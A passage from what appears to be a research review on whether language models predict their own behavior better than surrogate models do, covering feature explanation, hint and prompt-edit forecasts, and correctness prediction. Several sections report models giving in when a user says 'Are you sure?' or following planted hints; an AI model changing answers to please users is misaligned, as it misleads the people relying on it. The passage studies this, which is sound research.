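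This is strong evidence that resemblance can look like self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge. In the grammar experiment, stated and direct preferences were only weakly correlated, never above .25 even within one model, so a small self effect could easily go unnoticed. The models also had no training in describing themselves, and Binder and colleagues found that models had little ability to predict themselves without such training.

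The regression also has a weakness, because its estimate of the self effect depends on assuming that the relationship stays linear up to the end of the scale, where a model's resemblance to itself is always exactly 1. The seed variants help check this assumption, but only the OLMo-2 family had them.

Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the finetuning and uncontrolled differences between the models may explain the positive results of Binder and colleagues. GPT-4's relatively good forecasts of GPT-4o are compatible with this explanation.

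The temperature study by Song, Lederman and colleagues included a comparison that controls for resemblance without a regression. Each model judged its own sentence immediately after writing it, its own sentence in a new conversation that presented it as some model's output, and other models' sentences. Because a model has the same weights in both conversations, resemblance could not explain better judgments immediately after writing, though it could explain a model judging its own sentences better than other models' sentences in new conversations.

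The researchers found neither advantage. But every judgment was at chance level, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a benefit from either source. The same three-way comparison would be more informative for a property that models can judge at least moderately well.

### Relatives that explain the target as well as it explains itself

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens as a trained outsider becomes more like the target. Their outsiders, called explainer models, worked with more than text. Each received a direction in the target's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and had to describe in words what activates that direction. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".

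The target was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it and several other models to describe *features*, which are directions that already had descriptions, and tested them on 1,550 held-out features. A language model judged how well each new description matched the existing one. The researchers also tested the trained models on two less familiar inputs: the target's whole activation at one word, and the difference between its activations on two similar prompts. For these, a second model used the description to guess where in a text the direction would be active, and the score was the correlation between its guesses and the actual activity.

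All scores are multiplied by 100. The similarity column shows how closely the features' activity in the explainer tracked their activity in the target on the same text:

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Held-out features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 100% | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
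| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | – | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture as the target and very similar training, explained the target's features about as well as the target did on every measure. Llama-3-8B therefore also had whatever the target used to explain them.

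Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable but did much worse. Its activations contain twice as many numbers as the target's, so it needed a *projection*, a table of weights that converts one format into the other. In one version, the projection began with random values. In the other, the researchers first trained it on ordinary text to align the two models' activations, then trained the model to write descriptions.

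The fairest comparison is with a version of the target that Li and colleagues also finetuned with low-rank adaptation, which scored 76.0 on held-out features, 50.6 on whole activations and 34.0 on activation differences. Alignment closed about 84%, 56% and 39% of the gap to those scores, respectively. Much of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from the format of its input. It had received the same information about the target as every other explainer, but couldn't interpret it well in that format.

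A surrogate's performance depends on more than its similarity to the target. Qwen3-8B had almost no similarity by this measure, yet it described held-out features better than the unaligned Llama-3.1-70B. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-trained version of Gemma scored 57.1 and the target itself scored 43.5. The instruction-trained version was better at following instructions, which apparently outweighed any benefit the target had from explaining itself.

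#### How much data each explainer needed

The target also learned to explain itself from far fewer examples. With only 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer of the network, the explainers had already reached these shares of their final scores:

| Test | Target | Qwen3-8B | Copying the nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features, judged | 71% | 35% | 55% |
| Held-out features, by correlation | 80% | 24% | 56% |
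| Whole activations | 89% | 46% | 55% |
| Activation differences | 81% | 66% | 75% |

The last column is a baseline that finds the most similar training feature and repeats its description.

The size of a self-explanation advantage can depend heavily on the amount of data. On held-out features, with 0.8% of the data, the target's judged score works out to about 54 and Qwen's to about 25. With all the data, the gap shrinks from 29 points to six, so an experimenter who stopped at 0.8% would have reported an advantage nearly five times as large.

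More data narrowed the gap much less on unfamiliar inputs. The gap fell from about 35 points to 29 on whole activations and stayed close to 20 on activation differences. This resembles the plateau in Binder and colleagues' experiment, which also tested predictors on tasks that differed from their training. A distant model may eventually learn to handle the kinds of cases it trained on without learning to generalize as the target does.

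Translation can't account for everything, though. In another task, Li and colleagues ran a model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of the model's activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Explainers had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's 54.1% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general skill can't explain both gaps.

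The researchers then trained Qwen on the same task without giving it the replacement activation. It still scored 59.9% when predicting itself, above Llama's score with the activation, so trouble reading the activation can't be the only reason Llama did worse. Qwen presumably also benefited from having produced the original answers, because it could work out from the sentence what it would normally say.

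### A model's own abstractions

Most of these findings fit Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretation in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey attributes a model's advantage to privileged access to its own learned abstractions, which needn't involve explicit awareness of its processing.

In the animal example, the relevant abstractions would be whatever links "sheep, lion, cow" to "bear" inside the target. The target uses these links to continue the list, and can use them again when asked what the continuation would be. It doesn't need to represent itself as having them. A surrogate with different links will tend to predict a different animal, and records about countries and colors won't correct this.

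This interpretation explains why all of Binder and colleagues' surrogates matched their own behavior better than their targets'. It also explains why Llama-3-8B did so well with no more access to Llama-3.1-8B than the other explainers had, since the two models probably learned nearly the same abstractions. It fits Song, Mahowald and Hu's results less well, because the models' statements about grammar hardly reflected their own probabilities. Evidently, a model can have the relevant abstractions without using them when it answers a question about itself.

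### Grading surrogates by similarity

A single surrogate can't separate these explanations, because a distant model tends to be both a poor imitator and one with unfamiliar abstractions. A series of surrogates could do better. It might include a late checkpoint of the target (a copy saved shortly before the end of training), a model that differs only in its random seed, one of another size, and one from another company. The experimenter would first run each surrogate on the test prompts and count how often its response has the same property as the target's. Every surrogate would then train on the same records, with equal tuning, at several training-set sizes.

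The explanations predict different results:

| Why the surrogate falls short | What the experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| Too few records | Accuracy keeps rising with more records, or rises again with records from the test tasks |
| Difficulty of imitation | The surrogate gets many training examples wrong, and better tuning helps |
| Lack of resemblance | Accuracy rises with similarity to the target, and training on the target's records helps little more than training on the surrogate's own |

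The last comparison requires an extra copy of each surrogate, which is trained to predict its own behavior and then tested on the target. Because this copy has never seen the target's records, its score measures how accurately a model can predict the target just by resembling it.

The most informative prompts are those on which the target and a near-twin respond differently. Suppose the two models' responses have the same second character on 900 of 1,000 test prompts. A forecast that fits one model on those 900 also fits the other, so those prompts can't show which model the self-predictor is tracking. If its forecasts on the other 100 matched its own response 25 times and the twin's 25 times, they would reflect only how models of its type behave. If they matched its own response 45 times and the twin's five times, the self-predictor would be using something particular to itself.

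The overall scores would barely differ between the two cases. If the self-predictor is right on 480 of the 900 shared prompts, it scores 50.5% against either model in the first case. In the second, it scores 52.5% against its own responses and 48.5% against the twin's. It would make sense to search a large pool for prompts on which the two models differ, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did when they restricted their grammar analysis to sentence pairs on which at least 5% of models disagreed. But such prompts are likely to be hard, because near-twins will often differ where two responses are almost equally probable, and even a model with good access to itself could easily name the wrong one.

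The series also needs several surrogates that are very close to the target, because the benefits of similarity may not grow steadily. Stanton and colleagues' students went from poor to almost perfect agreement between *λ* = 0.25 and 0.375. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the median transfer fell from 35 points to six when the student was a differently trained model with the same starting weights. Neither effect involves introspection, but an experimenter who fitted a straight line through distant surrogates would mistake a jump of this kind for self-knowledge.

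Suitable models are available for some steps of the series, but not all. The Pythia models come with many checkpoints and with variants that change the starting weights and the data order separately. However, the most varied ones have only 160 million parameters, which may be too small, since even GPT-3.5 could barely forecast its own behavior better than other models could. OLMo-2 is a more promising target because it has seed variants with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

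## Forecasting whether a hint or a prompt edit changes the answer

People often want to know why a model answered as it did, for example whether it agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion. Cross-prediction can address a testable version of this question. The predictor forecasts whether the target's answer would change if someone removed a hint or otherwise edited the prompt. Researchers then make the edit and run the target again to see whether the forecast was right.

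Three experiments have compared self-predictors with surrogates on questions of this kind, and their results conflict. Binder and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage. Li and colleagues found a large one, but Karvonen and colleagues found none using the same two models.

### An example: renaming two parameters

One behavior that Karvonen and colleagues investigated was a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a Google model. A user asked it to explain an animation script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9.

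The names could be the cause, because "max" and "min" look like the limits of the output. To test this, an investigating model renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and collected 30 new responses. Only one contained the mistake, so the rate fell from 87% to 3%.

A predictor reads the original conversation, including Gemma's mistaken explanation, but not those new responses. It then reads a claim that renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct reply is "Yes", but it would have been "No" if the rate had fallen only to 80%.

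An outsider could forecast this correctly by knowing that language models often rely on names rather than arithmetic. A surrogate might also have learned from other records that Gemma makes this kind of mistake. Gemma itself could also, at least in principle, process the renamed function as it normally would and use the result in its forecast.

### Predicting the response to "Are you sure?"

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict when it will give in to a user who doubts its answer. The predictor was given a multiple-choice question and the target's answer. It then predicted, with a yes or no, whether the target would change that answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

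Both predictors were trained as in the main experiment and tested on held-out datasets. Llama 70B forecast its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained to forecast Llama, reached 76.5%. The most-common-answer baseline was 50%, so both had learned something about when a hint or prompt edit changes Llama's answer, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

In a second task, the user's question came with a remark that a Stanford professor favored option B, and the target answered B. The predictor had to say whether the target would have answered differently without the remark. Again, models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. Both tasks were hard, and most models had failed to beat the baseline on them in earlier trials.

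The "Are you sure?" figures cover only one direction, with Llama as the target, so a difference in general skill could hide a small advantage. Let *s* be GPT-4o's extra skill at this kind of forecast and *d* what Llama gains from forecasting itself. Then

$$d - s = 74.5 - 76.5 = -2$$

If GPT-4o were five points better than Llama at judging when an assistant gives in, Llama would still gain three points from forecasting itself. But for that gain to match the 16.7 points in the main experiment, GPT-4o would have to be almost 19 points better, which is unlikely. Something that helped Llama forecast its next word apparently did not help it forecast whether it would give in.

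### Removing a hint from an exam question

Li and colleagues added hints to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each hint named one of the four options at random. They worded the hints differently for the two target models so that each model would change its answer on some questions and keep it on others. When the option was B, Qwen3-8B got "Hint: The answer is B", while Llama-3.1-8B got a hint that the answer to "the previous, unrelated question" was B.

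The predictor read the question and the hint, but not the target's answer. It had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and which letter the target would then choose. If the hint is C, and the target answers C with the hint and A without it, the correct forecast is that the answer would change to A. If the hint is A, and the target answers A with or without it, the correct forecast is that the answer would remain A.

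Li and colleagues trained on 12,642 questions per target and tested on 1,395. They calculated three scores. Exact match requires both parts of the forecast to be right, while the answer score requires only the right letter. For whether the answer changes, they used an F1 score. For forecasts of "changed", this is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the changes that the predictor correctly forecast, *FP* its false alarms and *FN* the changes it missed. They calculated the same score for "unchanged" and averaged the two. A predictor that always gave the more common of the two forecasts would score only about 40 out of 100, because its score for the other one would be zero.

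| Target | Predictor | Exact match | Whether it changes (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

Each model forecast itself better than the other model did on every score. The exact-match advantage was 25.3 points for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama. By the same calculation as for the invented models A and B, forecasting oneself accounts for about 16 points on average, and Qwen's greater general skill accounts for about nine. Li and colleagues found the same two-way pattern when they replaced some of a target's activations instead of removing a hint.

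Training was necessary for this. Before it, Qwen predicted a change on only 8.6% of questions, although its answer changed on two-thirds of them.

The evidence is weaker on the narrower question of whether the answer changes. Qwen's advantage falls to 16.5 points and Llama's to 2.9. Li and colleagues give a standard error of 1.1 points for Llama's score and 0.0 for the surrogate's, but 0.0 can't be right for a test of this size. If the surrogate's standard error was also about 1.1 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the scores would be about three points, unless pairing the forecasts by question reduces it. So Llama's advantage on this score might be zero.

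#### How far the target's own answer goes

Qwen may succeed largely because it can answer the exam question while ignoring the hint. Because the hint names an option at random, about a quarter of hints should name the option that the target would have picked anyway, and removing these hints doesn't change the answer. Qwen's answer stayed the same on 33% of the test questions. That leaves only about 8% on which the hint named a different option and Qwen ignored it.

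A predictor that has Qwen's answer without the hint and always predicts that Qwen will follow the hint would be right about whether the answer changes on about 92% of questions, which gives an F1 score of about 90. Qwen scored 87.0, which it could have reached with hardly any information about when it resists a hint.

The same shortcut would not work for Llama, whose answer stayed the same on 63% of its test questions. On roughly 38% of the questions, its answer must have stayed the same despite a hint toward a different one. Predictions based on Llama's unhinted answers and the assumption that it follows every hint would be right only about 62% of the time. To do better, a predictor would have to identify which hints change Llama's answer, and the self-predictor was barely ahead on this target.

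Two targets are too few to establish this pattern, especially since Llama was also worse at naming its own unhinted answers. But the exact-match and answer scores have the same kind of built-in problem as first words. A target that simply answers the exam question will often name the right letter, while a surrogate that does the same will give its own answer, which may differ from the target's.

The surrogates may well have forecast their own reactions instead of their targets'. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment and found that the correct forecasts for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed on only 53% of questions. A surrogate that forecast its own reaction perfectly would therefore be right about the other model 53% of the time. Li and colleagues' surrogates scored 58.1% and 56.7%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used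 different hints, but the surrogates don't seem to have learned much that was specific to their targets.

### Claims about behavior in ordinary conversations

A hint is a possible cause of the model's answer that the experimenter added and already knows about. Karvonen and colleagues wanted questions about the varied causes of behavior in ordinary use, and were wary of relying on results from hints. They mention a method for training models' written reasoning that gained 35 points with hints but only two on a more general set of benchmark questions.

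Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses other models to find odd behaviors and test what causes them:

1. **Sampling.** The target responds 30 times to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
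3. **Investigation.** Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects new responses after each edit. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the fixed question to every response, which gives the rate of the behavior before and after the edit.
4. **Verification.** Opus scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the pipeline discards investigations with low scores.

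Each investigation yields up to four claims about specific edits, two true and two false. The false ones are plausible because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying. A model that isn't shown the outcome describes each edit, so the wording can't reveal it.

The labels depend on the measured rates, not on Opus's explanation. Even if Opus misunderstands why Gemma gets the range wrong, the claim about parameter names is still true because mistakes fell from 26 to one. But the investigator's choices affect which claims exist, and training on those claims may teach a predictor what kinds of edits tend to matter.

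For the test set, Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that disappeared when another agent made the edit in its own way. With Qwen3-8B as the target, 1,320 investigations produced 4,041 claims. After filtering and balancing true and false claims, 1,497 remained.

#### Self-predictors against surrogates

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about themselves and, in separate runs, claims about each other. Each predictor trained on 23,944 examples and then judged about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims.

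Neither model forecast itself better than the other model forecast it. An advantage like the 16.5 points that Li and colleagues found for Qwen would have been obvious in a test of this size.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the test claims to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target's behavior. It did about as well as the four trained models or slightly better. Asking a strong outside model whether an edit would matter would therefore have worked as well as training the target to forecast itself. The records may still be useful to an outsider, because training on them brought two much smaller models close to Opus, and a version of Opus trained on the same records might have done better still.

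#### What an outsider can read from the conversation

The tie may be partly due to the many clues in the conversation. In one example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma, which had access to software tools, looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in only one other place, as the default setting of an unrelated tool. A predictor could use this clue to forecast, without any information about Gemma's internal state, that changing the default would change Gemma's choice, which it did.

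On claims about Gemma, three untrained models from different companies did almost equally well. Opus 4.8 ranked a true claim above a false one 81% of the time, GPT-5.5 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Karvonen and colleagues also let these predictors use three tools that translate the target's activations into words or lists of concepts. None of the tools improved any model's forecasts, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. In the Twitch example, the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen xqc for his fame, and wrongly judged it less likely that the default setting mattered.

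This is weak evidence against privileged access, because a target might use its activations in ways that these tools can't capture. But it does show that information from inside the target doesn't automatically help with this task. The tool outputs almost always described both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but hardly any stated that one caused the other.

Self-knowledge could help more on other claims. When asked to introduce a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma wrote about the actor's secret donations to charity, but it no longer did so when "Crew" was replaced with "Fans". An outsider has little reason to expect this change, and the predictor gave it a probability of 34%. If a target can tell how it would read a slightly different headline, it should have the largest advantage on claims like this one. Comparing self-predictors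 and surrogates only on claims that strong outsiders get wrong would therefore be a more sensitive test than comparing them on all 1,497 claims.

### Explaining the conflict

The three experiments differ in more than their results:

| | Binder and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 70B and GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B |
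| Edit | Add "Are you sure?" or remove an opinion | Remove a hint | Many kinds |
| Does the predictor see the target's original answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the edit might change | A multiple-choice answer | A multiple-choice answer | Usually some feature of a longer text |
| Forecast | Yes or no | Changed or unchanged, and the letter | Yes or no |
| Exact-match or accuracy advantage | None | 25 and 7 points | None |

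Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. They raise the possibility that privileged access is a fragile effect that appears only in some setups. The choice of models can't explain the difference, although it did affect Zeng and colleagues' results on a related task.

Li's result is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. Guo and colleagues later trained Qwen3-8B to explain the effect of hints, and its explanations matched its own behavior better than its training labels, which described an earlier version of the model. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Li's experiment, so this is not an independent replication, and they didn't compare Qwen with a surrogate. Still, the result suggests that Qwen's forecasts are really connected to its own answers in this setting. If so, calling the effect "fragile" means only that it depends on the setting and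 doesn't explain which features of the setting matter.

Karvonen and colleagues also raise the possibility that broad tasks require more data. Both predictors may have to learn what generally influences the target before the self-predictor can learn to add information from its own internal state. That first stage is short for exam questions with one type of hint, but 23,944 examples might not be enough to complete it for claims about everything from code to comedy.

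This explanation fits the difference between Li's result and theirs, but not the "Are you sure?" result. That task is about as narrow as Li's, so any special access should have shown up quickly, yet GPT-4o forecast Llama at least as well as Llama did. In Li and colleagues' work on feature descriptions, the target's lead was largest with the least data, which also counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the tasks are so different. Training both predictors on increasing numbers of CHIVE claims would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the self-predictor should eventually forecast better than the other model.

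Behavioral drift could also have hidden an advantage, because the labels described each target as it was before training. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained another version of Qwen with a penalty for changing its ordinary responses. Its behavior stayed almost the same, but its forecasts did not improve. This makes drift an unlikely explanation, although the experiment was preliminary and covered only one target.

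#### An inference from the designs

The designs suggest another explanation, which none of these groups tested. Li's predictors had to name the letter that the target would answer without the hint. The target can compute that letter from the question, which gives it a direct advantage over a surrogate that would choose a different one.

Such a computation would help CHIVE's predictors much less. They already have the target's original response, so the self-predictor and the surrogate start from the same point. To simulate an edit internally, the target would have to apply the described change to the prompt, produce a new response of up to several hundred words, check it for the behavior and estimate how often that result would occur, all before writing "Yes" or "No". Binder and colleagues' models failed at much simpler forecasts about long responses. A self-predictor would probably have to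 rely on general knowledge and clues in the conversation, as any other model would.

The "Are you sure?" result fits this account fairly well. Both predictors could see Llama's first answer and had to judge whether Llama would change it under pressure. The opinion task fits less well. Llama could have worked out its answer without the professor's remark and compared it with the answer it gave, much as Qwen apparently did with hints, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o. Perhaps Llama couldn't disregard the remark while it remained in the conversation, or perhaps GPT-4o did equally well because it knew the correct answers. If a remark favors the correct option, a capable target would probably have chosen that option anyway.

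Karvonen and colleagues' own hint tests show that knowing the subject matter can help one model predict another's answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, after its training on CHIVE claims, whether removing a hint would change its answers to MMLU questions. Its error rates imply 65% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for Opus 4.8, which did not have that training. They think Opus benefited because answers that stayed the same without the hint were more likely to be correct. On moral judgments of Reddit posts, which have no answer key, Qwen reached 86.5% and Opus 77.5%.

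Qwen's lead on the Reddit posts comes closest to a self-prediction advantage in Karvonen and colleagues' results, but Opus had not been trained on Qwen's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues tested the cross-trained models only on CHIVE claims. Testing those models on the same 300 Reddit questions would show whether Qwen's lead came from predicting itself or from having been trained on its own behavior.

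Li and colleagues' experiment would be just as easy to probe further, because a first check needs only the existing forecasts. It would score only the questions on which Qwen and Llama choose the same letter without a hint, so a surrogate that forecasts by giving its own answer would also name the right letter. If the self-predictor's lead disappeared, that lead probably came from computing its own answer on questions where the surrogate would have chosen another. If the self-predictor still judged better whether the hint mattered, it would be using information about its own suggestibility, which is much closer to what people want to learn when they ask a model why it agreed with them.

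## Forecasting whether the target will answer correctly

A target might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia and still wrongly forecast that its answer will be right, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. Binder and colleagues note that their own task differs in this respect, since a model could easily compute the property from its response.

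The target might still have some information that other models lack. If its probabilities are spread over several cities, it is probably guessing, and Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could base its stated confidence on the probability of its answer.

An outsider has a different advantage, because many questions are hard for nearly every model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models from different companies, each with seven to nine billion weights. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. A surrogate that accurately forecast its own success would therefore usually be right about the target. Forecasting their own behavior helps surrogates here, although it made them less accurate in Binder and colleagues' main experiment.

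### How difficulty hides self-knowledge

A simple model separates what a predictor might know. Let the probability that target *t* answers question *q* correctly be

$$P_{tq} = \sigma(a_t - b_q + e_{tq})$$

where *σ* converts any number into a probability. Here *a*ₜ is the target's general ability, *b*_q is how hard the question is for models in general, and *e*_tq is whatever makes it easier or harder for this target in particular. Any model's record contains information about *b*, and the target's own record also reveals *a*. Knowledge of a particular target's strengths and gaps has to show up in *e*, and even some of that is in the record, for example if the target is unusually bad at chemistry.

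Suppose two targets, X and Y, answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 300. Of the remaining 100, X alone gets 50 right and Y alone gets the other 50. A perfect predictor of difficulty could forecast correctly for both targets on the 900 questions where both are right or both are wrong. On the other 100, it makes the same forecast for both targets, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Its accuracy averages 95% across the two targets, although it doesn't distinguish between them.

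Real predictors are much worse than that. Suppose that a difficulty predictor and X's self-predictor both get 80% of the agreed questions right, but the self-predictor has some knowledge of X's own gaps:

| Questions | Difficulty alone | Self-predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 900 on which X and Y agree | 80% | 80% |
| 100 on which they differ | 50% | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 77% | 78% |

When one in ten questions is disputed, a ten-point advantage on those questions adds only one point to the overall advantage. Scoring only the disputed questions would show the full ten points, but 100 of them are too few to measure the difference reliably. If one predictor's success on a disputed question were unrelated to the other's, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 750 disputed questions, or about 7,500 questions in all.

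Selecting the disputed questions can also introduce a bias. If either the target or the surrogate answers each one correctly, but not both, a surrogate that correctly forecasts its own success will always be wrong about the target. The self-predictor would then lead even if its forecasts relied only on the question's difficulty. It would be fairer to test on questions that split several other models, so that the selection doesn't depend on either predictor's own success. Ashuach and colleagues point out that training should still use all the questions. On the disputed ones alone, the two models' results are always opposite, so a predictor could learn to reverse its forecast of its own success.

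### The cross-training test of 2022

The two models in Kadavath and colleagues' cross-training test had 12 billion weights each. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the probability to forecast. They then added an output to each network and trained it to predict this probability from the question alone.

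In the test set, A alone answered 650 questions correctly and B alone answered 826. These are the average probabilities of success that each model gave after training on its own record:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecast for itself | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's forecast for itself | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer, though only by about six points. If both had learned only how hard questions are in general, they should have given higher probabilities to the same group. The forecasts were therefore partly specific to each model, but the specific part could have come from the records.

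To test that, Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model on the other's record. They scored the forecasts by *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Target | Forecast by A | Forecast by B | Self-prediction advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8631 | +0.0002 |
| B | 0.8460 | 0.8717 | +0.0257 |

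B had an advantage in forecasting itself, while A had almost none. By the same calculation as for the earlier pairs of models, a model gains about 0.013 on average from forecasting itself, and B is the better forecaster in general by about the same amount. The results were similar when only the questions where the two models differed were counted. Binder and colleagues call this evidence "mixed but generally positive", which is fair, though it is more mixed than positive.

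### Later comparisons with unrelated models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive recent comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They collected models' answers to MMLU exam questions, had another model grade them against the answer key, and finetuned predictors on roughly 10,000 graded examples per target. In one version, the predictor read only the question and the target's name, then judged whether the target would answer correctly.

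Their headline figures are accuracies. Llama3-70B forecast its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B forecast Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting "right" would have done just as well. The AUROC scores are more informative because a predictor can't raise them by giving the same forecast every time:

| Target | Forecast by itself | Forecast by the other model | Self-prediction advantage |
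|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) | +0.031 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) | −0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) | −0.007 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) | +0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) | −0.032 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) | +0.042 |

In every pair, one model forecast both targets better than the other did, so skill mattered more than whether a model was forecasting itself. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether their own answers are correct.

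The average advantage is nevertheless slightly positive in all three pairs, at 0.005 to 0.013, much as it was in 2022. These averages are too small to interpret with confidence, because the margin of error on each AUROC is nearly 0.02 with about 3,500 test questions. Qwen2.5-7B also appears twice as its own forecaster, and its two scores differ by 0.011, so repeating the training may change a score by as much as the supposed advantage.

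#### When the predictor sees the answer

In another version, the predictor also read the target's answer. It could then compare the answer with what it knew about the subject, so it was no longer forecasting behavior. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama judged its own, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen also judged its own answers better than Llama judged them (0.838 against 0.784).

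On average, models were slightly worse at judging their own answers, by about 0.015, both for this pair and for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. One likely reason is that a model that has learned something false will give the wrong answer and then judge it correct. A model from another company is less likely to make the same mistake.

Other studies also suggest that a model's estimates of correctness are not very specific to that model. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that many models could estimate the uncertainty of other models' answers in addition to their own. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's stated estimate of difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the model's own.

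### Learning from several models' records

If difficulty is largely shared across models, other models' records should help forecast whether a target will answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested this by finetuning one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models of 3 to 72 billion weights, and comparing it with eight copies that were each trained on a single target's record. All of these predictors could read the answers.

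The average AUROC rose from 0.825 with one record to 0.866 with all eight, and it rose for every target. Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the targets, predicted whether its own answers were correct better after training on all eight records (0.867) than after training only on its own (0.835). The combined predictor had eight times as many examples as each of the others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the extra examples helped even though most of them described models other than the target.

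Knowing which model was the target helped prediction surprisingly little. Xiao and colleagues trained a version that received only the question and the chosen option, so it couldn't identify a model by its writing style. Removing the target's name lowered this version's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. A predictor trained on the target's record alone reached 0.810.

The combined predictor also transferred to models that were missing from its training data. On Phi-3-mini, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own record. On Qwen3-32B, the two kinds of predictor scored nearly the same. When moved from MMLU to trivia questions, the combined predictor ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting the probabilities with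 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal et al., 2026) extended this approach to newer targets. Its predictor is an eight-billion-parameter model finetuned on 32,419 graded answers to 20 sets of text and image questions. The answers came from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from those models and averaged 0.814 on thirteen models that were not in its training data. It scored 0.804 on one of the thirteen, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the predictor was trained. Leaving five of the 20 question sets out of training at a time hardly changed its scores on those sets.

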